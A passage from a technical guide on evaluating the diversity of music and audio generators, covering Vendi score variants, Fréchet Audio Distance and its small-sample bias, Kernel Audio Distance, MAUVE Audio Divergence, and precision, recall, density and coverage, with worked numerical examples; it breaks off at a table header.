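The kernel, the formula that turns embeddings into similarities, matters as much. A common alternative to cosine similarity is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which for embeddings of length 1 equals $e^{-d/\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the cosine distance. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. For the four clips above, with $d = 0.2$, the score is 1.73 if $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 3.90 if $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. The clips and the encoder are the same in both cases, so a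 score with a Gaussian kernel means little without its bandwidth. Jalali and colleagues chose the smallest bandwidth that kept the variance of the score below 0.01 over repeated evaluations. This keeps the score stable but doesn't ensure that it matches what people perceive.

### Giving more weight to rare or common clips

Ecologists use a whole family of effective numbers, which differ in how much rare species count. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, carried the family over to eigenvalues:

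$$\text{Vendi}_q = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},$$

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues above zero. As $q$, the order, approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary Vendi score. Order 2 gives one divided by the average squared similarity, which needs no eigenvalues at all. At infinite order only the largest eigenvalue matters, and the score is $1/\lambda_{\max}$.

Changing the order of the Vendi score can change which of two models scores as more diverse. In the table, one model returns seven copies of a rock song plus an organ piece, a harp piece and a choir piece, while another returns five copies each of two songs. The example assumes that different songs have a similarity of zero.

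| Order $q$ | Seven copies and three other pieces | Five copies each of two songs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.83 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.19 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 2 |
| Infinite | 1.43 | 2 |

Low orders give a higher score to the model with three rare pieces, and high orders give it a lower score because the rock song dominates its output. A low order may be more useful to someone who generates hundreds of clips in search of something unusual. Someone who generates only two clips has about an even chance of getting the rock song both times, and a high order reflects this better.

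Pasarkar and Dieng recommend reporting a quality measure with two Vendi scores, one of order between 0.1 and 0.5 for diversity and one of infinite order for duplication. The lower end of that range is risky for music, where clips of the same kind differ slightly. These differences produce many tiny eigenvalues, which count almost as much as large ones at very low orders. Pasarkar and Dieng saw this effect in simulations of a small molecule. When they removed a shape that made up about 1% of the samples, the score changed clearly at orders 0.5 and 1 but little at very low or very high orders.

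Across 40 image generators, they found that models with better image quality had higher scores at infinite order, and concluded that these models produce many near-copies of their training images. This conclusion conflicts with the formula, because a large group of duplicates raises the largest eigenvalue and so lowers the score, as the seven copies do in the table. A tester should therefore look for duplicates when the score at infinite order is low. Even then, a low score reveals only one dominant group of duplicates, since ten different songs with two copies each would still score 10.

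### Removing the variety that comes from the prompts

The Vendi score of clips from many prompts mixes variety within prompts with variety across them, just as the total spread $T$ does. Jalali and colleagues separate the two with a second matrix. Let $K_X$ hold the similarities between clips and $K_T$ the similarities between their prompts. Multiplying the matrices entry by entry, which the symbol $\odot$ denotes, gives a high value only where both the clips and the prompts are alike. The Conditional Vendi score is

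$$\exp\Big(H\big(\tfrac1n K_X \odot K_T\big) - H\big(\tfrac1n K_T\big)\Big).$$

The Conditional-Vendi score is the effective number of distinct prompt-and-clip combinations divided by the effective number of distinct prompts. Roughly, it is the number of distinct clips per prompt. Dividing the ordinary Vendi score by it gives what Jalali and colleagues call Information-Vendi, which measures how much of the variety depends on the prompts.

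Two unrelated prompts with two clips each are enough to show how it works. Again, different songs have nothing in common.

| What the model returns | Vendi | Conditional Vendi | Information-Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| One song per prompt, twice | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The same two songs for both prompts | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Four different songs | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A model that repeats itself and a model that ignores its prompts both have a Vendi score of 2, but the conditional score differs between them. The Vendi score is the product of Conditional Vendi and Information-Vendi, which correspond to the within-prompt spread $W$ and the cross-prompt spread $B$ in $T = W + B$. The two parts multiply because they are effective numbers, whose logarithms add.

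If the prompts have nothing in common and each has the same number of clips, Conditional Vendi is exactly the geometric mean of the prompts' individual Vendi scores. Two prompts with scores of 1 and 4 yield 2, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.5. Jalali and colleagues proved that this holds approximately for prompts that form tight, well-separated groups, with each group treated as one prompt. The method can therefore work with one clip per prompt, as long as many prompts are near-paraphrases.

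Computing the prompt similarities requires a second encoder, which has the same problems as the audio encoder. If it gives every pair of prompts a similarity close to 1, the method removes nothing and returns the ordinary Vendi score. If it gives even paraphrases a similarity close to 0, and there is one clip per prompt, the result is close to 1 for any model.

The main evidence for the method comes from images. Jalali and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make pictures of up to ten kinds of animal. In one version the prompts named the animal, and in the other they referred only to "an animal". The ordinary Vendi score rose with the number of kinds in both versions. The conditional score rose clearly only in the second, where the model supplied the variety.

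In another test, they grouped 10,000 prompts by subject and scored pictures from PixArt-α, another image generator. Prompts about dogs had a conditional score of 82.8, compared with 21.3 for prompts about aeroplanes. They took this as a sign that the generator's variety is uneven, but the image encoder may distinguish dogs more finely than aeroplanes. The same doubt would arise in music if an encoder distinguished guitar tones better than harp tones. The size of the gap also depends on the order of the score. At order 2, the scores were 6.35 and 3.07, so the ratio fell from nearly four to about two.

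### When the score moves the wrong way

The Vendi score can fall when clips become less alike and nothing else changes. Mironov and Prokhorenkova showed this with three points on a circle, at angles of 0, 0.6 and 2.0 radians, compared by cosine similarity. Moving the last point to 2.1 radians takes it farther from both of the others, but the Vendi score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. The score therefore fails one of the requirements Pasarkar and Dieng list for a diversity measure, that it rise as items become less similar. They say that the Vendi family meets the same requirements as the ecological measures it is modeled on.

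This happens because eigenvalues measure squared length along an axis, and embeddings that point in opposite directions lie on the same axis. Two clips with exactly opposite embeddings have a Vendi score of 1, as if they were identical, although their cosine distance is 2, the largest possible. In the example on the circle, the last point moves toward the position opposite the first. A tester who uses cosine similarity should therefore check the matrix for strongly negative entries.

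Even a kernel without negative values doesn't guarantee the expected behaviour. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) gives an example with a Gaussian kernel in which the Vendi score falls when one distance grows and the others stay fixed. *Challenges of Generating Structurally Diverse Graphs* (2024) describes a case in which replacing an item with a duplicate raises the score from 1.81 to 1.86. Where figures are published, the wrong-way changes are all below 3%, so they are mainly a reason not to rank two models on a very small difference. They matter more when a generator is trained to raise the score, because training may exploit such cases.

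Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that no measure they reviewed met this requirement along with two others: a duplicate should always be worse than a new item, and small changes in distance should have small effects. They constructed two measures that meet all three, but both take too long to compute for practical use.

### How many clips the score needs

The score can't exceed the number of clips, so it can hide large differences between models when there are only a few clips per prompt. Suppose a model has ten equally likely songs for a prompt, with nothing in common. Its true score is 10, but four clips can score at most 4, and chance repeats bring the average down to about 3.36. A model with a thousand such songs would average 3.99, which is only 19% higher for a hundred times the variety. With 100 clips per prompt, the averages would be over 9 and over 90.

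The average distance between different clips avoids this problem because its expected value is the same at any sample size, 0.9 for the ten-song model and 0.999 for the thousand-song model. With a handful of clips per prompt, it makes sense to report both measures, since average distance gives a stable estimate and the Vendi score is sensitive to duplicates.

With cosine similarity, the score also can't exceed the number of values in each embedding, since there can't be more axes than that. If a CLAP encoder outputs 512 numbers, the score can't go above 512, even for a million clips. Real scores are usually far below this limit. Friedman and Dieng's score for real photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand categories, was about 44 out of a possible 2,048.

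One benefit of the ceiling is that the score levels off as the sample grows. Ospanov and Farnia (2024) tested this in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* using 768-dimensional embeddings of ImageNet images. With cosine similarity, the score had almost leveled off by 5,000 images. With a Gaussian kernel, which has no such ceiling, it was still rising noticeably at 20,000, about the most an ordinary computer can handle when computing the eigenvalues of the full matrix. Two models compared at that sample size could differ partly because one score was closer to leveling off than the other.

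Ospanov and Farnia's remedy is a truncated Vendi score, which keeps only the $t$ largest eigenvalues and adds an equal share of the remainder to each so that they sum to 1 again. For example, the eigenvalues 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 with $t = 2$ become 0.6 and 0.4. They proved that a sample size proportional to $t$ is enough to estimate it for any kernel, and with $t = 10{,}000$ the score settled shortly after 10,000 samples. But truncation changes the score, from 3.22 to 1.96 in this example, so truncated scores are comparable only at the same $t$. An alternative is the order-2 score, which they proved settles for every kernel without truncation.

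Conditional Vendi needs even more data, because the combined matrix $K_X \odot K_T$ can have as many nonzero eigenvalues as the product of the two embedding sizes. If the prompt and output embeddings each have 512 dimensions, that is about 262,000 eigenvalues. In the image experiments of Jalali and colleagues, the untruncated score had not settled at 25,000 samples, and the truncated score needed about 15,000. For music, 15,000 clips of 30 seconds would total 125 hours of audio. Generating a few clips for each of several hundred prompts and averaging the per-prompt Vendi scores takes far less compute.

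The Vendi score is rarely hard to compute with cosine similarity, because the $n \times n$ similarity matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a $d \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the length of the embedding. For example, 20,000 clips with CLAP embeddings need only a 512 × 512 matrix.

### No comparison with real music, and no measure of quality

The Vendi score depends only on the generated set, so it is useful when no suitable collection of real music exists. However, Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high score. A few damaged clips among good ones also raise the score. The model in the previous section that returns one rock song eight times and static twice scores 1.65, but it would score 1 without the static.

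Scoring real recordings the same way gives a point of comparison, though not a target. In Friedman and Dieng's image tests, no generator matched the score of the real pictures. In their molecule tests, the real data scored 404, and seven of the eight generators scored higher. A score above that of real data could mean useful novelty or a lot of implausible output, and it isn't possible to tell which from the score alone.

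The Vendi score needs a separate quality measure alongside it. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) applies the score to chord sequences and reports it with a measure of harmony, since neither is enough alone. A later section covers a quality-weighted version of the score and tests of whether diversity scores ignore quality.

### Comparing two models

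A comparison of a base model with its tuned version is only fair if everything except the model stays the same:

- the prompts, and the number of clips for each;
- the length of the clips, and how the tester combines their windows (in *DRAGON*, which used the score as a training reward, each piece entered as the average of nine CLAP embeddings);
- the encoder, including its exact version, and the kernel with its bandwidth;
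- the order $q$ and any truncation;
- the sampling settings, such as temperature and guidance strength, unless their effect is the subject of the test.

If one model has eight clips per prompt and the other has four, the tester can draw random sets of four from the eight, score each set and average the scores.

The bootstrap is a common way to get error bars. It redraws the data many times with replacement and records how much the score varies. Redrawing individual clips puts exact copies into the set, which lowers the Vendi score. Redrawing whole prompts avoids this problem because each prompt keeps its original clips and its own score. If both models answered the same prompts, the tester should redraw the same prompts for both and record the difference between their average scores each time.

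## Fréchet Audio Distance, and why it mixes quality with variety

Unlike the Vendi score, Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) compares a set of generated clips with a reference set of real recordings. Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues introduced it in *Fréchet Audio Distance* (2018) to judge software that cleans up noisy music. They tested it on recordings they had damaged in controlled ways, such as by adding noise or echoes. Across 21 distortions, it agreed with listeners better than three older measures did. None of these tests changed how varied the music was.

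FAD has since become the usual automatic score for music and audio generators, and *AudioGAR* (2026), which presents a new audio generator, still reports it. Retkowski, Stępniak and Modrzejewski (2024), in *Frechet Music Distance*, describe the original version for images as capturing both fidelity and diversity. The distance responds to both, but because it is a single number, it doesn't show which of them changed.

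### The formula and its two terms

Kilgour and colleagues passed one-second windows of audio through VGGish, starting a new window every half second, and pooled the windows from all the clips in a set. For each set they calculated the mean embedding $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. FAD is the Fréchet distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with these means and covariances:

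$$\text{FAD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big).$$

Here $g$ stands for the generated set, $r$ for the reference set, and $\operatorname{tr}$ for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better.

The first term is the squared distance between the two average embeddings. It rises if every generated clip has a hiss, but also if guitars appear more often in the generated clips than in the reference set.

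The second term is zero if the two covariances are equal. It rises if the generated clips vary too little, too much or in the wrong directions. If both sets vary along the same axes, it is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations along those axes. The trace of $\Sigma$ is the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean. For embeddings of length 1, this is the total spread $T$ from the earlier section on variety within and across prompts. Because Kilgour and colleagues pool the windows, the trace includes changes within a piece.

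### Three generators with the same FAD

If each embedding is a single number with standard deviation $\sigma$, the second term becomes $\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_r^2 - 2\sigma_g\sigma_r$, and so

$$\text{FAD} = (\mu_g - \mu_r)^2 + (\sigma_g - \sigma_r)^2.$$

Suppose the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean term | Covariance term | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
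| Shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Too narrow | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Too varied | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first generator's output has the same spread as real music but a slightly different mean, the second has half the spread, and the third has one and a half times the spread. Any of these changes could explain a rise in FAD from 0 to 0.25 after tuning. Even a shift in the mean may not indicate a loss of quality, because the mean also moves when a model starts producing more string music and less guitar music.

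A fall in FAD is just as ambiguous. A base model with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 1 scores 0.36. If tuning moves its mean to 0.2 but cuts its standard deviation to 0.6, the score improves to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. If the base model's mean was off because of poor sound quality, the tuned model sounds better but has lost 40% of its spread, and the score reflects only the net gain. Because the difference in standard deviation is squared, a 10% loss adds only 0.01 to the score.

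The same equivalence between shifting embeddings and shrinking their spread holds in hundreds of dimensions. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026) uses it to match different changes made to real embeddings by their Fréchet distance. Moving a cloud of embeddings by 10% of its radius adds exactly as much to the distance as pulling every point 10% closer to the centre, where the radius is the square root of the cloud's total variance.

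### Reporting the two terms separately

Publishing the mean and covariance terms separately requires no extra computation, and it would distinguish the shifted generator in the table from the other two. It would not show whether a generator's output is too narrow or too varied, because the difference is squared. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) makes this point about image generators, noting that swapping the real and generated sets leaves the Fréchet distance unchanged, so the distance has no direction. Publishing $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_g$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_r$ as well would show which set is more varied.

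The two terms still don't correspond to quality and variety. Suppose the reference is half acoustic music, at −1, and half electronic music, at +1, and a tuned model produces 90% electronic music. Its clips are just as good, but their mean is now 0.8 and their standard deviation 0.6. The mean term is 0.64 and the covariance term 0.16, so the mean term, which seems unrelated to variety, accounts for four fifths of the distance even though only variety has changed.

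Broken clips cause the opposite confusion by adding variance. If 5% of the clips from the narrow generator in the table are replaced with noise, half of it at −4 and half at +4, the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 1.02, the mean stays at 0, and FAD falls from 0.25 to almost nothing. In a real embedding, the noise would offset the lost variety less exactly, because it rarely lies in the directions where the music has become less varied, but $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_g$ would still rise.

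A mean and a covariance also cannot describe clusters. For example, a reference set might contain five kinds of music, at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which make up 5%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 5% of the set. A generator that produces only the kinds at −1 and 1, in equal amounts, has the same mean of 0 and the same variance of 1. Both terms of the distance are then zero, although three of the five kinds are missing.

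Starting from noise, Chen optimized 512 images solely to match the mean and covariance of real photographs' embeddings. The results still look like noise to a person, but they were closer to the reference than 512 real photographs were, with a distance of 24.7 against 58.6. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found a similar weakness with embeddings of music and audio. They removed half of the largest of ten clusters from a sample and moved the rest so that the mean stayed the same. A statistical test based on the Fréchet distance detected the loss in only 1 to 9 of 20 runs, depending on the encoder.

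A more informative check is to change the reference set. Retkowski and colleagues tried this with FolkRNN, which generates folk tunes as notes. All of its output was in C major, but only 67% of its training tunes were in a major key. Its distance from the full training set was 105.09. Its distance from the C major tunes alone, which excluded the modes it never produced, was 83.35, about a fifth lower. With two other combinations of encoder and file format, the distance fell by only 10% and 2%. For a second generator, which did use all the modes, the distance rose when they restricted the reference set.

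The reference set also determines how much variety gets the best score. *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (Gui, Gamper and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to sort the captions of MusicCaps, a common reference set of YouTube excerpts, and found that 39% of them described poor sound. A tuned model that stops producing hiss could therefore move away from MusicCaps. One of the paper's cleaner alternatives consists of 289 songs, mostly pop and rock. A model might score better against that set if it stopped producing jazz and Latin music.

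### Too high with too few clips

FAD tends to be too high when the sets are small. Retkowski and colleagues compared random samples from MAESTRO, a collection of 1,276 piano performances, with the whole collection, using FAD's formula with an encoder for written notes. Samples of 1,000, 500 and 100 performances scored 0.28, 1.62 and 11.14. The full collection scored 4.86 after they randomly altered the pitch of about one note in ten, which is lower than the score for the unaltered sample of 100.

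The sample mean and covariance can each be right on average while the distance is still too high, because, as Modrzejewski and colleagues explain, the distance is a non-linear function of them. In the mean term, chance moves the average of $n$ independent embeddings away from the true mean, and squaring makes every such error positive. The expected excess is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_g/n$, plus a similar amount for the reference set. In the covariance term, a small sample misses the spread in many directions. For example, 100 embeddings of 512 numbers each have no spread in at least 413 directions.

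The excess matters for a study of variety because it depends on the generator. Suppose a generator matches the reference perfectly, and both have Gaussian embeddings of 512 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If a tester knows the reference's mean and covariance exactly and generates 512 clips, the expected FAD is about 156 instead of 0. A generator whose spread is 15% too small in every direction has a true FAD of 11.5, but its expected score in the same test is about 144. The narrower generator gets the lower score because small samples underrepresent some directions, which makes both generators look too narrow, and this adds less to the score when the spread is smaller.

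Giving both models the same number of clips therefore isn't enough, as Chong and Forsyth (2019) argued for images in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. A stable score isn't enough either, because a score can vary little between subsets and still be much too high. Kilgour and colleagues recommended about 5,000 five-second clips, with 300 as a usable minimum, but they based this on how much FAD varied from one subset to another.

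Gui and colleagues adapted a correction from Chong and Forsyth that relies on the excess shrinking in proportion to $1/n$. Chung, Eu and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for a sound generator in *KAD*, where each doubling of the sample roughly halved the excess. The tester calculates FAD at several sample sizes, fits a straight line against $1/n$, and takes the line's value at $1/n = 0$, an infinitely large sample, as the corrected score, called FAD∞.

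Suppose model A scores 4.0 with 1,000 clips and 3.0 with 2,000. Its line is $2 + 2000/n$, so its FAD∞ is 2. Model B scores 3.5 and 3.0 with the same numbers of clips, so its line is $2.5 + 1000/n$ and its FAD∞ is 2.5. Model B looks better at 1,000 clips and the two tie at 2,000, but model A is closer to the reference.

Two details of how Gui and colleagues draw their samples can spoil the correction. They draw with replacement, so the same window can come up repeatedly. As the samples grow, they converge on the test set itself, and the line in principle leads back to the test set's uncorrected FAD. Drawing without replacement avoids this. They also draw windows rather than whole clips. Drawing whole clips is safer because windows from one clip resemble each other, so a thousand windows from ten clips contain much less information than a thousand separate clips.

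Another approach is to improve the covariance estimate. Retkowski and colleagues tried several methods on samples whose true distance was zero, and all of them overestimated the distance when samples were small. The best was basic shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards one with equal variance in every direction, so that no direction is left with zero variance.

### Kernel Audio Distance

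Chung and colleagues proposed Kernel Audio Distance (KAD) as a replacement that needs no Gaussian assumption. It measures the similarity $k$ of two embeddings with the Gaussian kernel from the previous section, and its bandwidth is the median distance between pairs of reference embeddings. KAD then combines three averages:

$$\text{KAD} = 100\,\big(\bar k_{gg} + \bar k_{rr} - 2\,\bar k_{gr}\big).$$

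The first term is the average similarity between two different generated clips, the second is the average similarity between two different reference clips, and the third is the average similarity between a generated clip and a reference clip. If generated and reference clips have the same distribution, all three terms have the same expected value and KAD is zero on average. Any difference between the distributions makes KAD's expected value positive.

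Leaving out the self-pairs removes the small-sample bias. Individual scores still vary by chance and can fall below zero. In the test by Chung and colleagues with 100 to 3,839 generated clips, this random error stayed smaller than the bias of FAD. KAD also agreed better than FAD with listeners' ratings of nine sound-effect generators, but the listeners rated quality, so this result is not evidence about variety.

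The three generators from the earlier table show what KAD does with spread. The reference's own average similarity, $\bar k_{rr}$, is 0.56.

| Generator | FAD | $\bar k_{gg}$ | $\bar k_{gr}$ | KAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| Too narrow | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 6.4 |
| Too varied | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 3.4 |

In this example, KAD weighs a loss of spread more heavily than a shift, and a shift more heavily than an excess of spread. But it still combines both properties in one number, and a larger shift would also bring the first generator to 6.4. The column $\bar k_{gg}$ is more useful because comparing it with $\bar k_{rr}$ shows whether the generated clips are more alike than real ones (a higher value) or less alike (a lower value). Chen's diagnostic for image generators uses this comparison to label a difference between the two sets as too narrow or too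 varied, and it labeled the output of two generators under strong guidance as too narrow. Anyone who calculates KAD already has both averages and could publish them.

In theory, a kernel of this kind can detect any difference between two distributions, including missing clusters, but with realistic samples it often fails to. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested KAD with its default bandwidth on 780 embeddings per set, using three encoders for music and audio. KAD detected a 10% shift and a 10% shrinkage in every run, but when they removed half of the largest cluster and kept the mean fixed, it detected the loss in fewer than a tenth of the runs. It also mostly missed rotations, in which the embeddings keep their total spread but vary in different directions.

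With a bandwidth of about 0.22 times the default, KAD detected the rotations in every run and detected duplicates when they made up 8–10% of a sample. Chung and colleagues had advised against narrow bandwidths because those at or below 0.1 times the default responded badly to increasing sound damage. The 0.22 setting is above that range, so the two findings don't contradict each other. A study of variety could reasonably report KAD at both the default bandwidth and 0.22 times the default.

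### MAUVE Audio Divergence

Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, take up the problem of clusters directly with MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD). They chose its components through controlled tests, which a later section covers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Turn every generated and real clip into one MERT embedding.
2. Divide the embeddings into clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.
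3. Count what share of the real clips falls in each cluster, which gives a histogram $P$, and do the same for the generated clips, which gives $Q$.
4. Compare the histograms with MAUVE, a measure from research on generated text, and report $-\ln(\text{MAUVE})$.

MAUVE mixes the two histograms in varying proportions, $R = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, and calculates how far each of them is from the mixture. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$ is large if the generator often produces clips in clusters where real music is rare. In contrast, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)$ is large if real music fills clusters that the generator seldom reaches. For each $\lambda$, the pair

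$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R)}\big)$$

is a point on a curve, where $c$ is a constant, and MAUVE is the area under the curve. Identical histograms have an area of 1 and therefore a MAD of 0.

The curve separates implausible output from missing variety, but the area under it combines them. If real clips fill four clusters equally and a generator uses only two of them, MAD is about 1.3 with $c = 5$, the default in the MAUVE software. If real clips instead fill two clusters and the generator spreads its output equally over those two and two others, half of its clips resemble nothing in the reference. MAD is still about 1.3, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ reflects the curve without changing its area. The two histograms show the difference, so they are worth publishing alongside the score.

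MAD also has a ceiling. With the default $c = 5$, it is about 5.5 whenever no cluster contains both real and generated clips, however far apart the two sets are. In a comparison of seven music generators by Huang and colleagues, the two worst scores were 5.32 and 5.48. If they used that default, those two generators shared hardly any clusters with real music, and their scores could barely have risen even if their output had become less varied.

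The generator that produced only two of the five kinds of music had a FAD of zero, but the histogram would show that the other three were missing. But the histogram is hardly sensitive to variation within a cluster. If all of a generator's rock clips were copies of one song, and rock made up the same share of its output as of the reference, the histogram would barely change.

FAD, KAD and MAD also pool the clips from all prompts, so a good score is weak evidence of diversity among clips from the same prompt. A generator that always produced the same piece for a given prompt could match the reference on all three metrics if the prompts were varied enough.

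## Precision, recall, density and coverage

FAD is the sum of a mean term and a covariance term. Its formula contains neither precision nor recall, though people sometimes describe it as a combination of the two. Researchers compute precision and recall from the same embeddings to find out whether the generated clips are unlike real music or cover too little of it, which FAD alone does not show.

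*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced these two measures for generative models because models that fail in different ways can get the same score on a single metric. Most later work builds on the nearest-neighbour version that Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues proposed in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). Naeem, Oh and colleagues then added density and coverage in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) to fix faults they found in precision and recall. This work was mostly on images, but the measures need only embeddings, so they apply equally to audio.

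### A ball around each clip

Take $N$ real clips $r_i$ and $M$ generated clips $g_j$, all as embeddings. Around each real clip, draw a ball $B(r_i)$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other real clips. Where real clips lie close together the balls are small, and an unusual recording gets a large one. Then draw balls $B(g_j)$ around the generated clips in the same way, each reaching the $k$-th nearest other generated clip. The four measures count which clips fall into which balls:

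$$\begin{aligned}
\text{precision} &= \frac1M\sum_j \mathbf 1\big[g_j \text{ is in at least one } B(r_i)\big]\\
\text{recall} &= \frac1N\sum_i \mathbf 1\big[r_i \text{ is in at least one } B(g_j)\big]\\
\text{density} &= \frac1{kM}\sum_j \big(\text{number of balls } B(r_i) \text{ that contain } g_j\big)\\
\text{coverage} &= \frac1N\sum_i \mathbf 1\big[B(r_i) \text{ contains at least one } g_j\big]
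\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Precision and density indicate quality, and recall and coverage indicate variety. Only recall uses the balls around generated clips.

Precision, recall, density and coverage usually use Euclidean distance between embeddings. If all embeddings have length 1, cosine distance gives the same four scores because it ranks neighbours in the same order.

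### A worked example

Suppose each embedding is a single number and $k = 1$. Real clips lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and generated clips lie at 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5.

Each real clip is 1 away from its nearest real neighbour, so the real balls run from −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. All four generated clips fall into both the ball around 1 and the ball around 2, so precision is 1. Density is 2 because each generated clip falls into two balls. Coverage is 0.5 because two of the four balls contain a generated clip. The generated clips are 0.1 apart, so their own balls together run from 1.1 to 1.6. Recall is 0 because no real clip lies in that range.

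Adding one broken clip at 10 creates a ball with a radius of 8.5, because the clip's nearest generated neighbour is at 1.5. The ball runs from 1.5 to 18.5 and contains the real clips at 2 and 3.

| | Four similar clips | The same clips and a broken one |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.8 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.5 |
| Density | 2 | 1.6 |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall has risen from 0 to 0.5 although the model has produced nothing new that resembles real music. The broken clip is far from every other clip, so its ball is very large, and every real clip inside that ball counts as music the model can reproduce. Naeem and colleagues proposed coverage to avoid this problem. Coverage uses only the balls around real clips, because they reasoned that real sets contain fewer outliers than generated ones. The clip at 10 falls into none of these balls.

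Naeem and colleagues saw the same effect with generated pictures of faces and bedrooms. They set aside roughly the most isolated tenth of the pictures, which tended to be distorted, and gradually mixed them back in. Recall rose by more than 11% for the faces and 15% for the bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

Density addresses a similar problem in precision. A damaged recording in the reference set has a large ball, and precision counts any generated clip inside it as realistic. With $k = 5$, a clip that falls into only that ball gets a fifth of a point from density. But density can hide failures. In the table, it is 1.6 even when one clip in five is broken, because the other four score 2 each. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, cap each clip's contribution at 1 and limit the radius of unusually large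 balls. Their version gives 0.8 here.

### Music that becomes rare, and music that repeats

Recall's second weakness is that it may not fall when a kind of music becomes rarer without disappearing. Preference tuning may have this effect on music like the organ songs in the earlier example, which a reward model rated slightly below guitar songs. Naeem and colleagues simulated this with ten clusters of points, moving more and more of the generated points into one cluster. Coverage fell gradually throughout, but recall didn't fall until that cluster held 90% of the generated points. As the other clusters thin out, their remaining points lie farther apart, so the balls around them grow and still contain the real points nearby.

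Coverage can still be high for a very repetitive model. In the worked example, a generator that returned only two pieces, at 0.5 and 2.5, a thousand times each would reach all four real balls and have a coverage of 1. Its recall would be 0, because the distance between copies is zero, which shrinks their balls to points.

The clipped coverage of Salvy and colleagues is a partial remedy. The ball around a real clip gets full credit only if it contains at least $k$ generated clips, and partial credit if it contains fewer. They rescale the result so that replacing 30% of a perfect set with bad samples lowers the score to 0.7. The score drops when a kind of music becomes too rare, but five copies of one song still count as much as five different songs in the same ball.

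### The best possible coverage is below 1

Even a perfect generator misses some real clips by chance. Pick one real clip and line up all the other clips, real and generated, by their distance from it. Its ball is empty of generated clips only if the $k$ nearest clips in the line are all real. If the generated clips come from the same distribution as the real ones, every order is equally likely, and the expected coverage is

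$$1 - \frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}.$$

When the real and generated distributions are identical, expected coverage is about $1 - 1/2^k$ for large sets of equal size, or 0.5 for $k = 1$ and 0.969 for $k = 5$. Naeem and colleagues recommend $k = 5$ with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated samples. Recall has no such formula. When Naeem and colleagues compared two identical distributions in 64 dimensions, recall was only 0.67.

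The ceiling drops when there are fewer generated clips than real ones, which changes how to read a result from music. In *Diff-A-Riff*, Nistal, Pasini and colleagues (2024) measured the coverage of a system that generates single-instrument accompaniments. They used CLAP embeddings and compared batches of 500 clips with 5,000 real ones. Held-out real accompaniments scored 0.18. The description of the measure gives no $k$, but for these set sizes the formula yields 0.17 with $k = 2$ and 0.38 with $k = 5$. The system's best coverage, 0.17, is therefore almost as high as that of real audio and should not be read as reaching 17% of real music.

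For that best result, the system received the CLAP embedding of a real track from the evaluation set for each clip, so much of the variety came from real music. Coverage fell to 0.05 when the system received text descriptions written by ChatGPT instead. This may be partly because the descriptions didn't match the mix of instruments in the reference set.

### How music and audio papers use the measures

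Processing the reference set differently can also change the scores. *Diff-A-Riff* compared generated clips with real recordings that had passed through the system's own audio codec. A follow-up, *Improving Musical Accompaniment Co-creation via Diffusion Transformers* (2024), used the original recordings, and the same model got different scores. A codec leaves traces in the sound, so testers have to process the reference set the same way for every model they compare.

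Novack, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Presto! Distilling Steps and Layers for Accelerating Music Generation*, trained a music diffusion model to work in 4 steps instead of 80. Their reference set was 32-second pieces of the instrumental music in Song Describer, a collection of captioned recordings. They report using a CLAP encoder trained on music to compute FAD and presumably used it for the other measures too, but they don't give $k$ or the number of clips.

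| Model | Density | Recall | Coverage |
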